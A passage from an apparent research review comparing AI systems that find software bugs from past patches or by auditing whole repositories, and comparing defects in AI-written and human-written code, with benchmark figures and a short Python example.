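Lin and Chen gave KNighter the patches that had led SpecAuditor to its 71 bugs, and KNighter found none of them. They attribute this partly to checkers that copied details of the patches too closely. They also asked Claude Sonnet 4, without giving it any rule, whether the affected code was vulnerable. It flagged seven of the 71 functions, but only one bug when given whole files. These tests favour SpecAuditor because they include only bugs it had found, and nobody has run it on KNighter's 92 bugs. Still, KNighter's result shows that the right patch doesn't guarantee a checker that finds related bugs.

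Written checkers are cheaper to use repeatedly. Processing KNighter's 61 patches cost about $15 in total, and scanning after that takes mostly processor time, plus a model's fee for filtering the reports. At BugScope's rate of about 12 cents per seed, judging all 7,000 uses of `devm_kzalloc` would cost about $800.

Direct judgement need not be that expensive, though. SpecAuditor covered a kernel of about 29 million lines for $164.73, less than $6 per million lines, because it sent the model only the code its rules pointed to. Yang and colleagues had argued that a thorough scan by a model could cost hundreds of dollars, which they considered prohibitive. For a project as important as Linux, that seems affordable occasionally but wasteful after every change. About $143 of SpecAuditor's cost was for the search itself, and another full scan would cost that much again.

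A checker also gives the same result every time it runs on the same code with the same settings, while a model's answer may change. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, address this by querying the model several times and checking whether its verdicts agree. But a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. In a single run on the 79 sampled reports, KNighter's filter accepted 22 false alarms. When Yang and colleagues ran it five times and kept only the reports it accepted in at least four runs, 20 of those false alarms remained.

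Neither approach clearly makes the learned rule easier to inspect. Almost any programmer can understand BugStone's one-sentence rules, whereas KNighter's checkers require knowledge of the Clang analyser. But a checker's code determines what it will report, so a developer can trace a false alarm to a particular line and correct it. A model can misapply a one-sentence rule. In one case, BugStone's model also applied a rule about `clk_prepare` to `clk_prepare_enable`, a different function. Lin and Chen discarded 12 rules that were correct as written because the model could not apply them reliably even to the code they came from.

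Direct judgement has a clearer advantage with bugs whose pattern is hard to program. One of SpecAuditor's rules concerns `pcim_enable_device`, which arranges for the kernel to release a device automatically. If the program also releases the device after an error, the device is released twice, but only one release is visible in the code. A person who knew this could write a checker for that function. Writing a checker that covers every function that arranges an automatic release would be much harder, because someone would first have to identify them all.

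Fixed rules often fail because they lack information about the project, not because the pattern can't be programmed. A model can supply some of that information before the search begins. VulGenie, the system in *Patch-Guided Vulnerability Detection*, extracted 198 rules from 150 Java patches and applied them with static analysis. About 82% of the rules were correct, and 177 of the 198 were absent from CodeQL. VulGenie used the rules to find 46 new vulnerabilities in ten popular applications. SpecAuditor's extended rules might also serve as instructions for writing checkers, at least where a program can easily check the deciding evidence.

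SpecAuditor is weak on bugs that don't involve a particular function or data structure, such as an addition that overflows. BugStone's model saw one function at a time, so it raised a false alarm when the function's caller released memory. It also missed violations in long functions with several ways to exit.

### What a count of new bugs can show

The confirmed bugs are good evidence that a pattern taken from one patch applies to other code, because they were not in the teaching examples and the researchers usually did not know about them in advance. They are better evidence than a high score on old bugs, which may have been in a model's training data. But KNighter and SpecAuditor both learned from Linux patches and searched Linux, where the same functions and conventions recur, so their bug counts are weak evidence that patterns transfer to other projects. The 2026 version of *One Bug,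 Hundreds Behind* provides some evidence of such transfer. It reports that BugStone searched the 100 most popular Python projects and found critical vulnerabilities that could let attackers make a program run their own commands.

The KNighter and SpecAuditor results provide little evidence on whether bug patterns learned from past patches transfer to AI-written code. The bugs KNighter found were on average more than four years old, and those SpecAuditor found were more than seven, so people must have written most of the code that contained them.

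The counts also can't be used to rank the systems, because they depend on how many patterns the researchers tried, how common those patterns are, how much code they searched and how many reports they had time to check. KNighter's total rose by almost half when its researchers added more null-pointer patches without improving the method. BugStone's 246 confirmed violations came from a sample of less than 2% of its reports and include problems that KNighter's researchers might not have counted as bugs.

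A count also doesn't measure recall. BugStone cleared about 126,000 of the places it examined. On the benchmark it found 86% of the bugs, and if that rate held in the kernel, it would have missed about 2,300 violations. The true number could be much higher, since the benchmark excluded many difficult cases. The researchers could have roughly estimated the number by checking a few hundred of the cleared places as carefully as they checked the 400 flagged ones. The estimate would still cover only violations of BugStone's 135 rules.

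Another option is to test a system on held-back bugs that people discovered by other means. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes an agent that studied bugs disclosed from 2023 to 2025 and wrote itself a long auditing procedure. The researchers then tested it on serious bugs disclosed in 2026. With such a procedure, an open-source model succeeded in 11.3% of cases, more than OpenAI's commercial security tool. The test covered many kinds of bug rather than bugs similar to those fixed by a particular patch, so KNighter or BugStone might do better on the patterns they were built to find. A system that misses almost nine in ten known bugs could still produce an impressive list of new ones if it searched enough code.

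## Audits of whole repositories: what AI agents find and what maintainers fix

BugScope, KNighter and BugStone all start from a bug that somebody has already fixed. How much such an example helps depends on what an agent would find without it. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents old copies of up to 20 open-source projects to audit, without teaching them any bug pattern, then compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers had since fixed.

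### 2,457 bugs from 18 months of fixes

The projects use Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and range from a PDF library to a web framework. The researchers copied each one as it stood on 1 January 2025, then went through the 13,254 commits (recorded changes) made from then until 1 July 2026. A model picked out 4,296 commits that corrected a program's behaviour. It extracted 4,763 bugs from them, because one commit can fix several.

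The researchers excluded 1,418 of these bugs because they could not trace them back to code in the January copy. An agent with the full revision history ruled out 844 more, for example because a later commit had introduced the bug. After the researchers merged duplicates, 2,457 bugs remained.

This reference set contains some mistakes. The researchers checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12. A model rejected 17 of the same 100, including only six of the researchers' 12. The researchers kept the whole set, so even a perfect auditor would probably reach a recall of only about 90%.

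An agent may describe a known bug in different words or place it a few lines away, so a program compared every finding with every known bug in the same project and discarded pairs that had little in common. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged whether fixing one bug in each remaining pair would also fix the other. In a trial with 67 matches that experts had confirmed, this method found 65 or 66 each time and added at most one wrong match. Matching errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the low recall.

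### An audit in 740 passes

Agents that audited a whole project in one session stopped after a few findings. Across all 20 projects, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65, and both had recall below 1%.

The researchers then divided the projects' 4,468 source files into 740 groups and started a new session, or pass, for each group. Large files with many connections to the rest of the code usually got their own pass. In each pass, the agent received the full text of the group's files, a summary of the project, and excerpts from the functions on either side of each call into or out of those files. It could also open any other file. The table shows some of the results.

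| Audit | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra-high effort | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, single session | 86 | 0.6% | 17.4% | $94 |
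| GPT-5.6 Luna, single session | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% | $1 |

The highest recall in any full run was 20.8% and the highest precision was 8.1%. Most of the improvement over a single session came from dividing the work. Luna's recall was already 5.8% with the same 740 passes but only a short prompt and a list of files.

Recall closely followed the number of findings, while precision hardly changed. Stronger models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 audited only five of the projects. Its recall on those five was 21.2%, compared with 9.5% for Sonnet 5, but their precision was almost equal (10.0% and 9.7%).

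A model can find more in repeated runs than in one. Ten runs of Luna at medium effort produced 7,472 distinct findings, and the last five runs added almost 1,800 of them. A project has a limited number of bugs, so if more runs kept producing new findings indefinitely, most of them would eventually have to be false.

### Why low precision does not mean false reports

PROBE counts a finding as correct only if maintainers fixed that bug within the 18 months, so a real bug that nobody fixed lowers precision as much as a false report. The 8.1% is therefore not comparable with BugScope's 77% on six large projects, where the researchers judged whether each report was true.

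To get a comparable figure, Paina and colleagues gave 100 findings from each of nine models to a panel of four AI judges, which could run the code and had to try to demonstrate each bug. The panel confirmed about 85% of the findings on which it reached a verdict. It confirmed 96% of those that matched a maintainer's fix and 84% of those that didn't. The rate was between 89% and 95% for six of the models but only 64% for Sonnet 5.

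Three of the four judges were also among the nine models, so the panel may share some of the auditors' mistakes. As a check, one of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher accepted 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43, an acceptance rate of 75% if the unsure cases are left out. The panel had confirmed nine of the 34 rejected findings and rejected none of the 103 accepted ones, so it was probably a little lenient. Even if every unsure case were false, 57% of the 180 would be real, about seven times the best precision.

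Even a perfect auditor would score low on this measure, because maintainers had not finished fixing the January bugs. Paina and colleagues estimated from the rate of fixes that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of these bugs within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. An auditor that reported only the bugs fixed within either period would have a precision of 26% to 47% when measured against the 2,457 fixed so far. Estimates further ahead are too uncertain to be useful, because three curves that fit the data about equally well give eventual totals ranging from 13,000 to 750,000 fixes.

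If the ten-year estimates hold for the agents' findings, maintainers would fix only 21% to 27% of them in that time. If about 85% of the findings are real bugs, more than two-thirds of those bugs would remain after a decade at the current pace.

### Different kinds of bug

A model sorted the maintainers' fixes and the agents' findings into 33 types. These five show some of the largest differences.

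| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled boundary value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

The bug in `share` would belong in one of the first two rows, so agents already report that kind of bug readily without examples. A missing branch is harder to notice because the existing code may be correct. For example, a program may accept only two of the three date formats listed in its documentation, and an auditor has to know about the third to find the bug.

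An average run produced about twice as many findings as there were fixes, so the percentages exaggerate the shortage of missing branches among the findings. On average, a run reported 400 missing branches, compared with 439 that maintainers fixed. The agents could evidently find this type of bug, but most of the ones they found were different from the ones maintainers fixed. Missing table entries were scarce even by count, with 38 in an average run and 124 among the fixes.

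The agents agreed with each other much more than with the maintainers. Within a typical bug type, two runs of Luna overlapped about six times as much as one run did with the maintainers' fixes. The agreement extended to models from other companies. If nine runs of Luna had all found a particular reference bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% if none of the nine had.

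The models may agree because some bugs are easier than others to see in code, rather than because they share an unusual bias towards certain bugs. People who read the same files might agree on those bugs too. PROBE can't test this because it has no human auditors. It compares agents that read code with maintainers who learn of bugs in any way, so it can't tell whether a difference comes from AI versus people or from reading software versus using it.

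The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers gave every agent the same list of things to look for, which included off-by-one errors, empty inputs and wrong conditions, but not missing table entries or unfinished features. They compared bug types only in runs with these instructions.

### Three possible explanations

The agents may lack the maintainers' sense of which bugs matter. Their long lists of minor bugs are poor evidence for this, because the researchers had told them to report every plausible bug, even speculative ones. When agents reported only a few bugs, their choices were closer to the maintainers'. Of the 65 bugs that Luna found in single sessions, 21 (32%) matched a fix, which is within the range estimated for a perfect auditor. Sonnet 5 did less well, with 15 matches out of 86. These numbers are small, but they suggest that maintainers would often want to fix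 the bugs an agent mentions first.

Alternatively, maintainers may not have noticed most of the bugs that agents find. Paina and colleagues argue that if maintainers merely lacked time, the bugs they left would be of the same types as those they fixed. This is a fair argument about lack of time, but it is weak if maintainers didn't notice the bugs, because whether they notice a bug probably depends on its type. Users are likely to complain if an advertised feature doesn't work, but a slightly wrong result for a rare input may go unnoticed for years.

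A third possibility is that reading code reveals different bugs from using the software. About 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appear only in a particular environment, under certain timing or load, or when a person looks at the output, compared with 10% of agents' findings. But this difference can't explain most of the low recall. Even if all the bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found were among the other 79%, its recall on those would be only about 26%.

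Use can also show maintainers which inputs matter. A program may mishandle thousands of unusual inputs, but people actually send only some of them. Knowing which ones is a form of the system knowledge that human auditors described in interviews. Much of that knowledge isn't in the code, and running the code doesn't supply it either. Agentic-pbt, an earlier tool that the researchers tried, tests Python functions on inputs it generates itself, and its recall was 0.9%.

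These explanations overlap, since a bug that nobody triggers is easy to miss and may not matter much. Researchers could learn more by reporting a random sample of the findings to the maintainers and counting how many they choose to fix.

PROBE does not show whether labelled examples would bring what agents report closer to what maintainers fix. Its agents received no such examples, and the researchers removed the revision history so that the agents could not look up the later fixes. This also removed every fix from before 2025, from which an agent might have learned what usually goes wrong in each project. A follow-up could restore those older fixes for some runs and give other runs an equal number of fixes from an unrelated project.

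Higher precision in that experiment might not make the audits more useful. If maintainers have overlooked the bugs that agents find, teaching agents to imitate past fixes could make the agents miss those bugs too.

### Audits with written lessons or past bugs

Other researchers have given agents lessons from past bugs, though in narrower audits. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) tested 37 public security skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They ran each skill with each of four models on 100 Linux vulnerabilities published in June 2026. The agents had no revision history, but they were told which files to inspect, so they didn't have to search the whole kernel.

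Only 11.1% of the 14,800 runs were fully correct, meaning that they identified the right function, statement and type of vulnerability. The rate varied widely between models, from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and between skills, from 3% to 15.75%. It varied even more by type of bug. The rate was 39.5% for out-of-bounds writes, where the size of the memory and the amount written often appear close together, but below 5% for six other types, including memory leaks and locking errors.

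The researchers then had a model rewrite five of the best skills. The model examined the runs that had missed a vulnerability, identified where each had gone wrong, and added steps to address the recurring failures. On 100 other Linux vulnerabilities, the rewritten skills raised the share of fully correct runs from 6.05% to 11.20%.

This is fairly direct evidence that written lessons from missed bugs can help with new ones, since the same models tried the same bugs with the old and new versions of the skills. But every run used some skill, so the results don't show how well an agent would do with none. The comparison also didn't include skills that a model had revised without seeing any missed bugs, which might have improved just by becoming more thorough. Xue and colleagues measured only whether runs found the known vulnerability, so the new skills may also have produced more false reports.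 All 200 vulnerabilities came from Linux, so the lessons may not transfer to other projects.

*Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more specialised guidance for auditing four programs that implement consensus protocols, which keep a group of computers in agreement even when some of them fail. The researchers summarised recurring bug patterns from confirmed bug reports about such programs, leaving out simple coding errors. The agents used these patterns to propose a sequence of failures, then wrote and ran a test to see whether that sequence broke the protocol.

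With four different models, the system found 15 previously unknown bugs in the protocols' logic. The same models with ordinary code-reading tools found 22 simpler bugs, such as integer overflows, but no logic bugs. Part of this difference arises because Liu and colleagues designed their system to ignore simple errors.

They also never tested the system without its library of bug patterns. They did remove a step that uses the bugs already found in an audit to suggest others, and the system then found 3 logic bugs instead of 11. Those earlier bugs are in effect examples from the program under audit, so the drop suggests that such examples help. However, the system found at most one bug when they removed any of the four other parts they tested, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the examples in particular.

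In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents audited and repaired programs in rounds until they reported no more serious flaws. They sometimes missed other instances of a bug pattern they had just reported, and one program, `make`, needed 14 rounds.

### What large deployments add

Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing have used Claude Mythos Preview, which PROBE did not test, to search important software for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic (2026), Mythos Preview and other Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%.

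As with PROBE, a high proportion of the reported bugs were real, but a low proportion were fixed. Anthropic's count of confirmed vulnerabilities also includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach.

However, the number of patches depends as much on the maintainers' workload as on their priorities. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that many reports were recent, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. The first reason still partly applies, because new reports keep arriving.

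Organisations that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. *TitanCA* (Zhang, 2026) describes another AI system that found 203 confirmed vulnerabilities in open-source software, all since fixed. These figures exclude reports that developers rejected, but they show that maintainers will fix many overlooked bugs once somebody points them out. This supports the second explanation of PROBE's results, at least for security flaws, which are more urgent than most of the bugs in PROBE.

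There is also some evidence that Claude rates vulnerabilities as more severe than maintainers do. Among Glasswing findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Part of the gap may come from selection. Anthropic gives priority to serious vulnerabilities, so findings that Claude had overrated were more likely to reach maintainers.

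Garrity, who works for a security company, also questions how many of the findings are real. About five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. Of five vulnerabilities reported in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false reports. But one project is a small sample, and Anthropic may withdraw a finding for reasons other than its being false.

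Glasswing's results suggest that a stronger model can find far more bugs. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, over ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the results don't rule out that examples would help such a model, because some of the audits were guided. Anthropic and its partners wrote skills for Mythos Preview and used a program that maps a codebase and picks likely targets. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether those skills contain examples of past bugs, and it gives no results for the same model without the skills.

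## How defects in AI-written code differ from those in human-written code

BugScope, KNighter and BugStone learned mostly from fixes to human-written code, so their usefulness on AI-written code depends on how often models make the same mistakes as people. The mix of defects may differ, because models often write a function without seeing the code that will call it and sometimes use names that don't exist.

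### What early models got wrong

In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 faulty Python functions into ten categories by hand. Each function had failed tests and was written by one of three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder or Codex, from its signature and docstring (a short description of what it should do).

The most common category, at 21%, was misunderstanding the task. Missing corner cases came next at 15%. For example, Codex wrote a function to check whether an address refers to the computer it runs on. The function recognised `localhost` and two standard numeric addresses, but not the computer's own name. Nearly 10% of the faulty functions used something that didn't exist, such as the undefined function `find_path_to_glob`. Another 8% did something that wasn't requested, such as sorting a program's option flags when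 the task was only to return them.

The mix of bugs depended on the model. Syntax errors appeared in 9% of CodeGen's faulty functions but only 3% of those from Codex, the strongest of the three models. Missing corner cases appeared in 6% of CodeGen's faulty functions and 24% of Codex's. These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't mean that Codex missed more corner cases overall. A stronger model makes fewer obvious errors, and a larger share of its remaining errors are hard to notice.

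Tambon and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that most of the bug categories in the literature also occur in human code, and singles out invented functions, objects and libraries as particularly relevant to AI. But few of the studies it covers identified these inventions as the cause of a bug.

### The same functions written by people and models

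*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects with versions that three models wrote from each function's docstring. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added C, for a total of 787,562 functions. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

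The researchers counted defects with a separate analyser for each language (Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy) and security problems with Semgrep, which matches code against known patterns. The table shows some of the largest differences, in thousands of warnings. All four authors attempted the same functions, so the numbers in each row are comparable.

| Warning | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
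| Unused parameter (Python) | 27 | 33 | 112 | 213 |
| Operating-system command injection (Python) | 2.2 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Poor check for unusual conditions (Python) | 13.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Sensitive information in a log (Java) | 3.7 | 6.9 | 30.0 | 9.3 |
| Buffer overflow (C) | 29.2 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 14.2 |
| Race condition (C) | 3.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.7 |

Command injection and race conditions were more common in the models' code. Command injection is like SQL injection, but the attacker's text goes into an operating-system command. In a race condition, the result depends on timing, as when a file changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Human-written Java code drew more warnings about tangled control flow, which the researchers associate with mature projects.

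In C, human code had more high-severity security warnings than any model's code, mainly because of buffer overflows. Much of the difference comes from length, since the human functions averaged 26.4 lines and gpt-oss's averaged 14.5. Per line, Qwen had about as many overflow warnings as people did, gpt-oss had about 40% more, and DeepSeek had roughly twice as many. Improta and colleagues suspect that the shorter functions often leave out error handling and edge cases, which would make comparing whole functions unfair, but nobody tested whether the functions worked.

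The models were also at a disadvantage because they received only a signature and a brief description, whereas the human author knew the project. A person filling in a function with an unexplained `ctx` parameter might ignore it too. The unused parameters may therefore reflect missing context more than how models write code when they can read the whole repository.

### Which differences persist in a newer model

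These models are old (GPT-3.5's functions date from 2023), so Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four-fifths as long in C. They drew 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and did not show the older models' excess of boilerplate problems.

The security difference remained, with Semgrep flagging 30.2% of Opus 4.8's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. Most of the gap was in Python, where Opus 4.8's code had 26 command injection warnings and the human code had 8. In C, Opus 4.8's code had 18 race condition warnings and the human code had 9, though chance could explain a difference that small.

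However, the researchers chose these tasks because code from at least two of the older models had drawn several warnings on them, including warnings of the same type. A task that leads one model to write code with a command injection flaw may well lead another to do the same. The result is decent evidence that some of the older models' defects persist, but it can't show how common they are in ordinary work.

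### Changes by coding agents in real projects

Agents usually have access to the project they are changing, and often to its tests. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 repositories. They ran analysers on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit, and counted only new warnings on lines the commit changed.

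About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. The most common was an error handler that catches every kind of error. Of the 28,931 correctness issues, 82% were references to names the analyser considered undefined. In one case, Devin added a call that passed a variable named `cache`, which didn't exist, so the method would crash when called. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

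The invented objects in Tambon and colleagues' list still appear, but they are concentrated in few places. All the correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, about 0.5% of the total. Liu and colleagues also did not compare against human-written code, so we can't tell from their figures whether people would have done better.

Three studies compare agents with people in real projects, and their results conflict. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted how often a merged change needed a fix within 30 days. Human annotators and then Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether a later change fixed the earlier one, and Claude's positive verdicts were right about 90% of the time. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high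 for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The agents may have had different tasks from the human programmers, and their changes may have been reviewed less. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent changes have no recorded human review. A bug that a reviewer would have caught in a person's code may therefore have reached the project when an agent wrote it.

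In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript changes from the same underlying dataset for eight types of suspicious security pattern. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agent changes and 4.6% of human ones. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agent changes and 2.2% of human ones. In Improta and colleagues' Java functions, however, all three models hardcoded more credentials than people did. Perhaps a model given only a docstring makes up a placeholder password, while an agent can see where the project keeps the real one.

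Agents also differed from one another. Projects reverted 6.1% of changes by OpenAI Codex (a coding agent that shares its name with the earlier model) and 14.5% of those by Devin, compared with 11.5% of those by humans. But Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to each change's most-edited file, so some of those commits may have undone other changes.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports evidence that AI commits do not systematically introduce more defects. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file was by an agent less often than the agent's share of all commits would predict. For Claude Code, the ratio of actual to predicted frequency was 0.33. But this measure counts only fixes by people, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent, so it could miss many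 bugs that agents introduce.

### What analysers leave out

Those of these comparisons that break defects down by type relied on analysers or pattern searches, which detect only the patterns that somebody has written a rule for. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this problem, but they didn't report what kinds of defect the fixes repaired.

Suppose a person and a model each leave 100 bugs in the same set of functions. If an analyser has rules for 40 of the person's bugs and 10 of the model's, the model's code will appear to have a quarter as many bugs. This kind of error is plausible because most rules are based on human mistakes, and the analyser would be most likely to miss mistakes that only models make.

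Improta and colleagues argue that an analyser's false alarms affect every author equally and so cancel out when authors are compared in the same language. That is reasonable for many rules, but they note exceptions, such as the nearly half of warnings about human Python code that were for accessing members a class marks as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. The argument also doesn't cover missed bugs, which cancel out only if the analyser misses the same share of each author's bugs. Such a comparison would need to establish this first.

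Where researchers have checked analysers against other evidence, the analysers did badly on AI-written code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 AI-written samples and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated a similar share secure (60%), but its verdicts on individual samples matched the human ones only 65% of the time. CodeQL's matched 61% of the time, the same rate that a tool would get by calling every sample secure.

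Test results are similar. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 62% to 87% of the working programs on one benchmark failed at least one security test, while analysers flagged only about 5%. On another benchmark, the analysers caught 80% to 94% of insecure programs, but its creators had chosen tasks whose solutions analysers flag. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports that three analysers each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of 44 AI-written samples.

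The counts by type are therefore better evidence that models make certain known mistakes than that they avoid others. Command injection in AI-written Python is probably a real problem, since it appears across several models and in many functions. A low count for missing corner cases would be very weak evidence that models handle them, because few analysers could detect a missing case without a description of what the function is for.

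### Subtle flaws

Tests miss many flaws too. A flaw is subtle if the code compiles, passes its tests and reads plausibly but breaks an unstated requirement. The function `share` has a subtle flaw if a caller can pass it zero and none of its tests cover that case.

An example adapted from one of Liu and colleagues' cases involves ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages. Claude Code had written code to load a page's stored details, roughly like this:

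```python
def load_details(path):
    data = {}
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            data = json.load(f)
    except:
        pass
    return data
```

Suppose the function passes two tests. One gives it a valid file and expects the contents, and the other gives it a path where no file exists and expects an empty result. But the `except` line catches every error, so the function also returns an empty result when the file exists but is damaged. This violates the unstated requirement that unreadable details must not count as missing ones. If the program later saves the empty result, it will overwrite a file that somebody might have been able to repair.

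Changing `except:` to `except FileNotFoundError:` fixes this. Both tests still pass, so they can't tell the buggy version from the fixed one. (ArchiveBox's real code got a fix within hours.)

An analyser flagged the broad handler, but Liu and colleagues counted 41,374 such handlers, and many may be harmless. If the file were only a temporary cache, starting again with an empty one could be right, and the same lines would be a clean example. An auditor has to find out what the data is for, just as it has to find out whether any caller of `share` can pass zero.

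Security requirements often go unstated. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 feature requests from real projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of them but secure code for only 11.8%, so at least 79% of its working solutions were insecure. The researchers chose only requests that human programmers had first handled with vulnerable code, so the result can't show whether agents or people write less secure code. It does show that models often fail where people had failed. Giving the agents hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem.

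### Do models copy flaws from examples?

Showing a model correct code might work better than a hint that describes a danger in words. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, using 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. For each function, they gave a model either the vulnerable or the patched version, with otherwise identical instructions for writing code, then checked whether the vulnerability reappeared.

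Showing models the patched version did not significantly reduce how often they reproduced vulnerabilities. The differences ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%, and the baseline rate was about 45% either way. Telling the models to copy the pattern exactly, rather than loosely imitate the style, made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from patterns the models learned in training rather than from the code they were shown.

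The evidence for no effect is weaker than it sounds. The paper counts 287 cases in which a vulnerability appeared only after the model saw vulnerable code, and about 187 (an average of 31 per model) in which it appeared only after the model saw the patch. If the cases were independent, chance would rarely produce such an imbalance. They were not fully independent, since all six models worked from the same functions, but a small benefit from good examples is still possible. The functions also came from BigVul, and Risse and colleagues found that most of the "vulnerable" labels they checked in that dataset were wrong. If a patch removes no real vulnerability, showing it to a model can't prevent one. The paper also sometimes describes reproduced vulnerabilities as "detected", which makes it harder to know what the counts measure.

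The experiment shows at most that one unexplained piece of secure code does little to make a model write securely. The model saw only one version of each function, so it had no second version to compare and no way to tell which line mattered. A labelled pair in an auditor's prompt would supply both the comparison and a way to identify the line.

Writing code and auditing it are also different tasks. People often overlook flaws they know about until somebody asks them to look, as reviewers did with MD5 in Braz and colleagues' study. A model may likewise write an unsafe command by default but recognise one when asked. Wu and colleagues tested detection separately, and the six models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66. They gave the models no examples, so the test doesn't show whether examples help a model audit code.

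### Which patterns should carry over

Patterns about what an operation requires should carry over best. Whoever wrote the code, a pointer that may be null needs a check, and a command should not contain unfiltered outside text. Models do break such rules. In about 17,000 cases, DeepSeek-Coder's C functions ignored a return value that they should have checked. Most of BugStone's rules describe this kind of mistake. Where a bug is more common in AI-written code, as command injection seems to be in Python, the same auditor should also be more precise.

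Race conditions follow the same pattern in human-written and AI-written code, but existing methods are weak at detecting them. In Xue and colleagues' tests on Linux, for instance, the agents rarely identified locking errors.

Auditors can detect some mistakes typical of models without learning from labelled examples. An ordinary static analyser can find most undefined names, and running the code will usually reveal calls to functions the model invented.

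Examples from AI-written code would be most useful where the code runs and the mistake looks deliberate. For example, a function `fetch(url, timeout)` might never use `timeout`. Callers believe they have set a limit, and every test passes on a fast network, but the program can hang when a server stops responding. An analyser does not distinguish this parameter from hundreds of thousands of other unused ones. A useful set of examples would include several unused parameters that callers rely on, and near-identical clean cases, such as a parameter that a function accepts only because a shared interface requires it. Past human fixes probably contain some of these, but the older models produced unused parameters far more often than people did.

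The same applies to behaviour that nobody requested, like Codex's sorting, and to short functions that leave out a case. The auditor can't recognise either from the code alone, so each example would have to include the request or other evidence of what the function was supposed to do. Omissions need particular attention because AI auditors may miss them too. In PROBE, missing branches made up a much smaller share of the agents' findings than of the maintainers' fixes.

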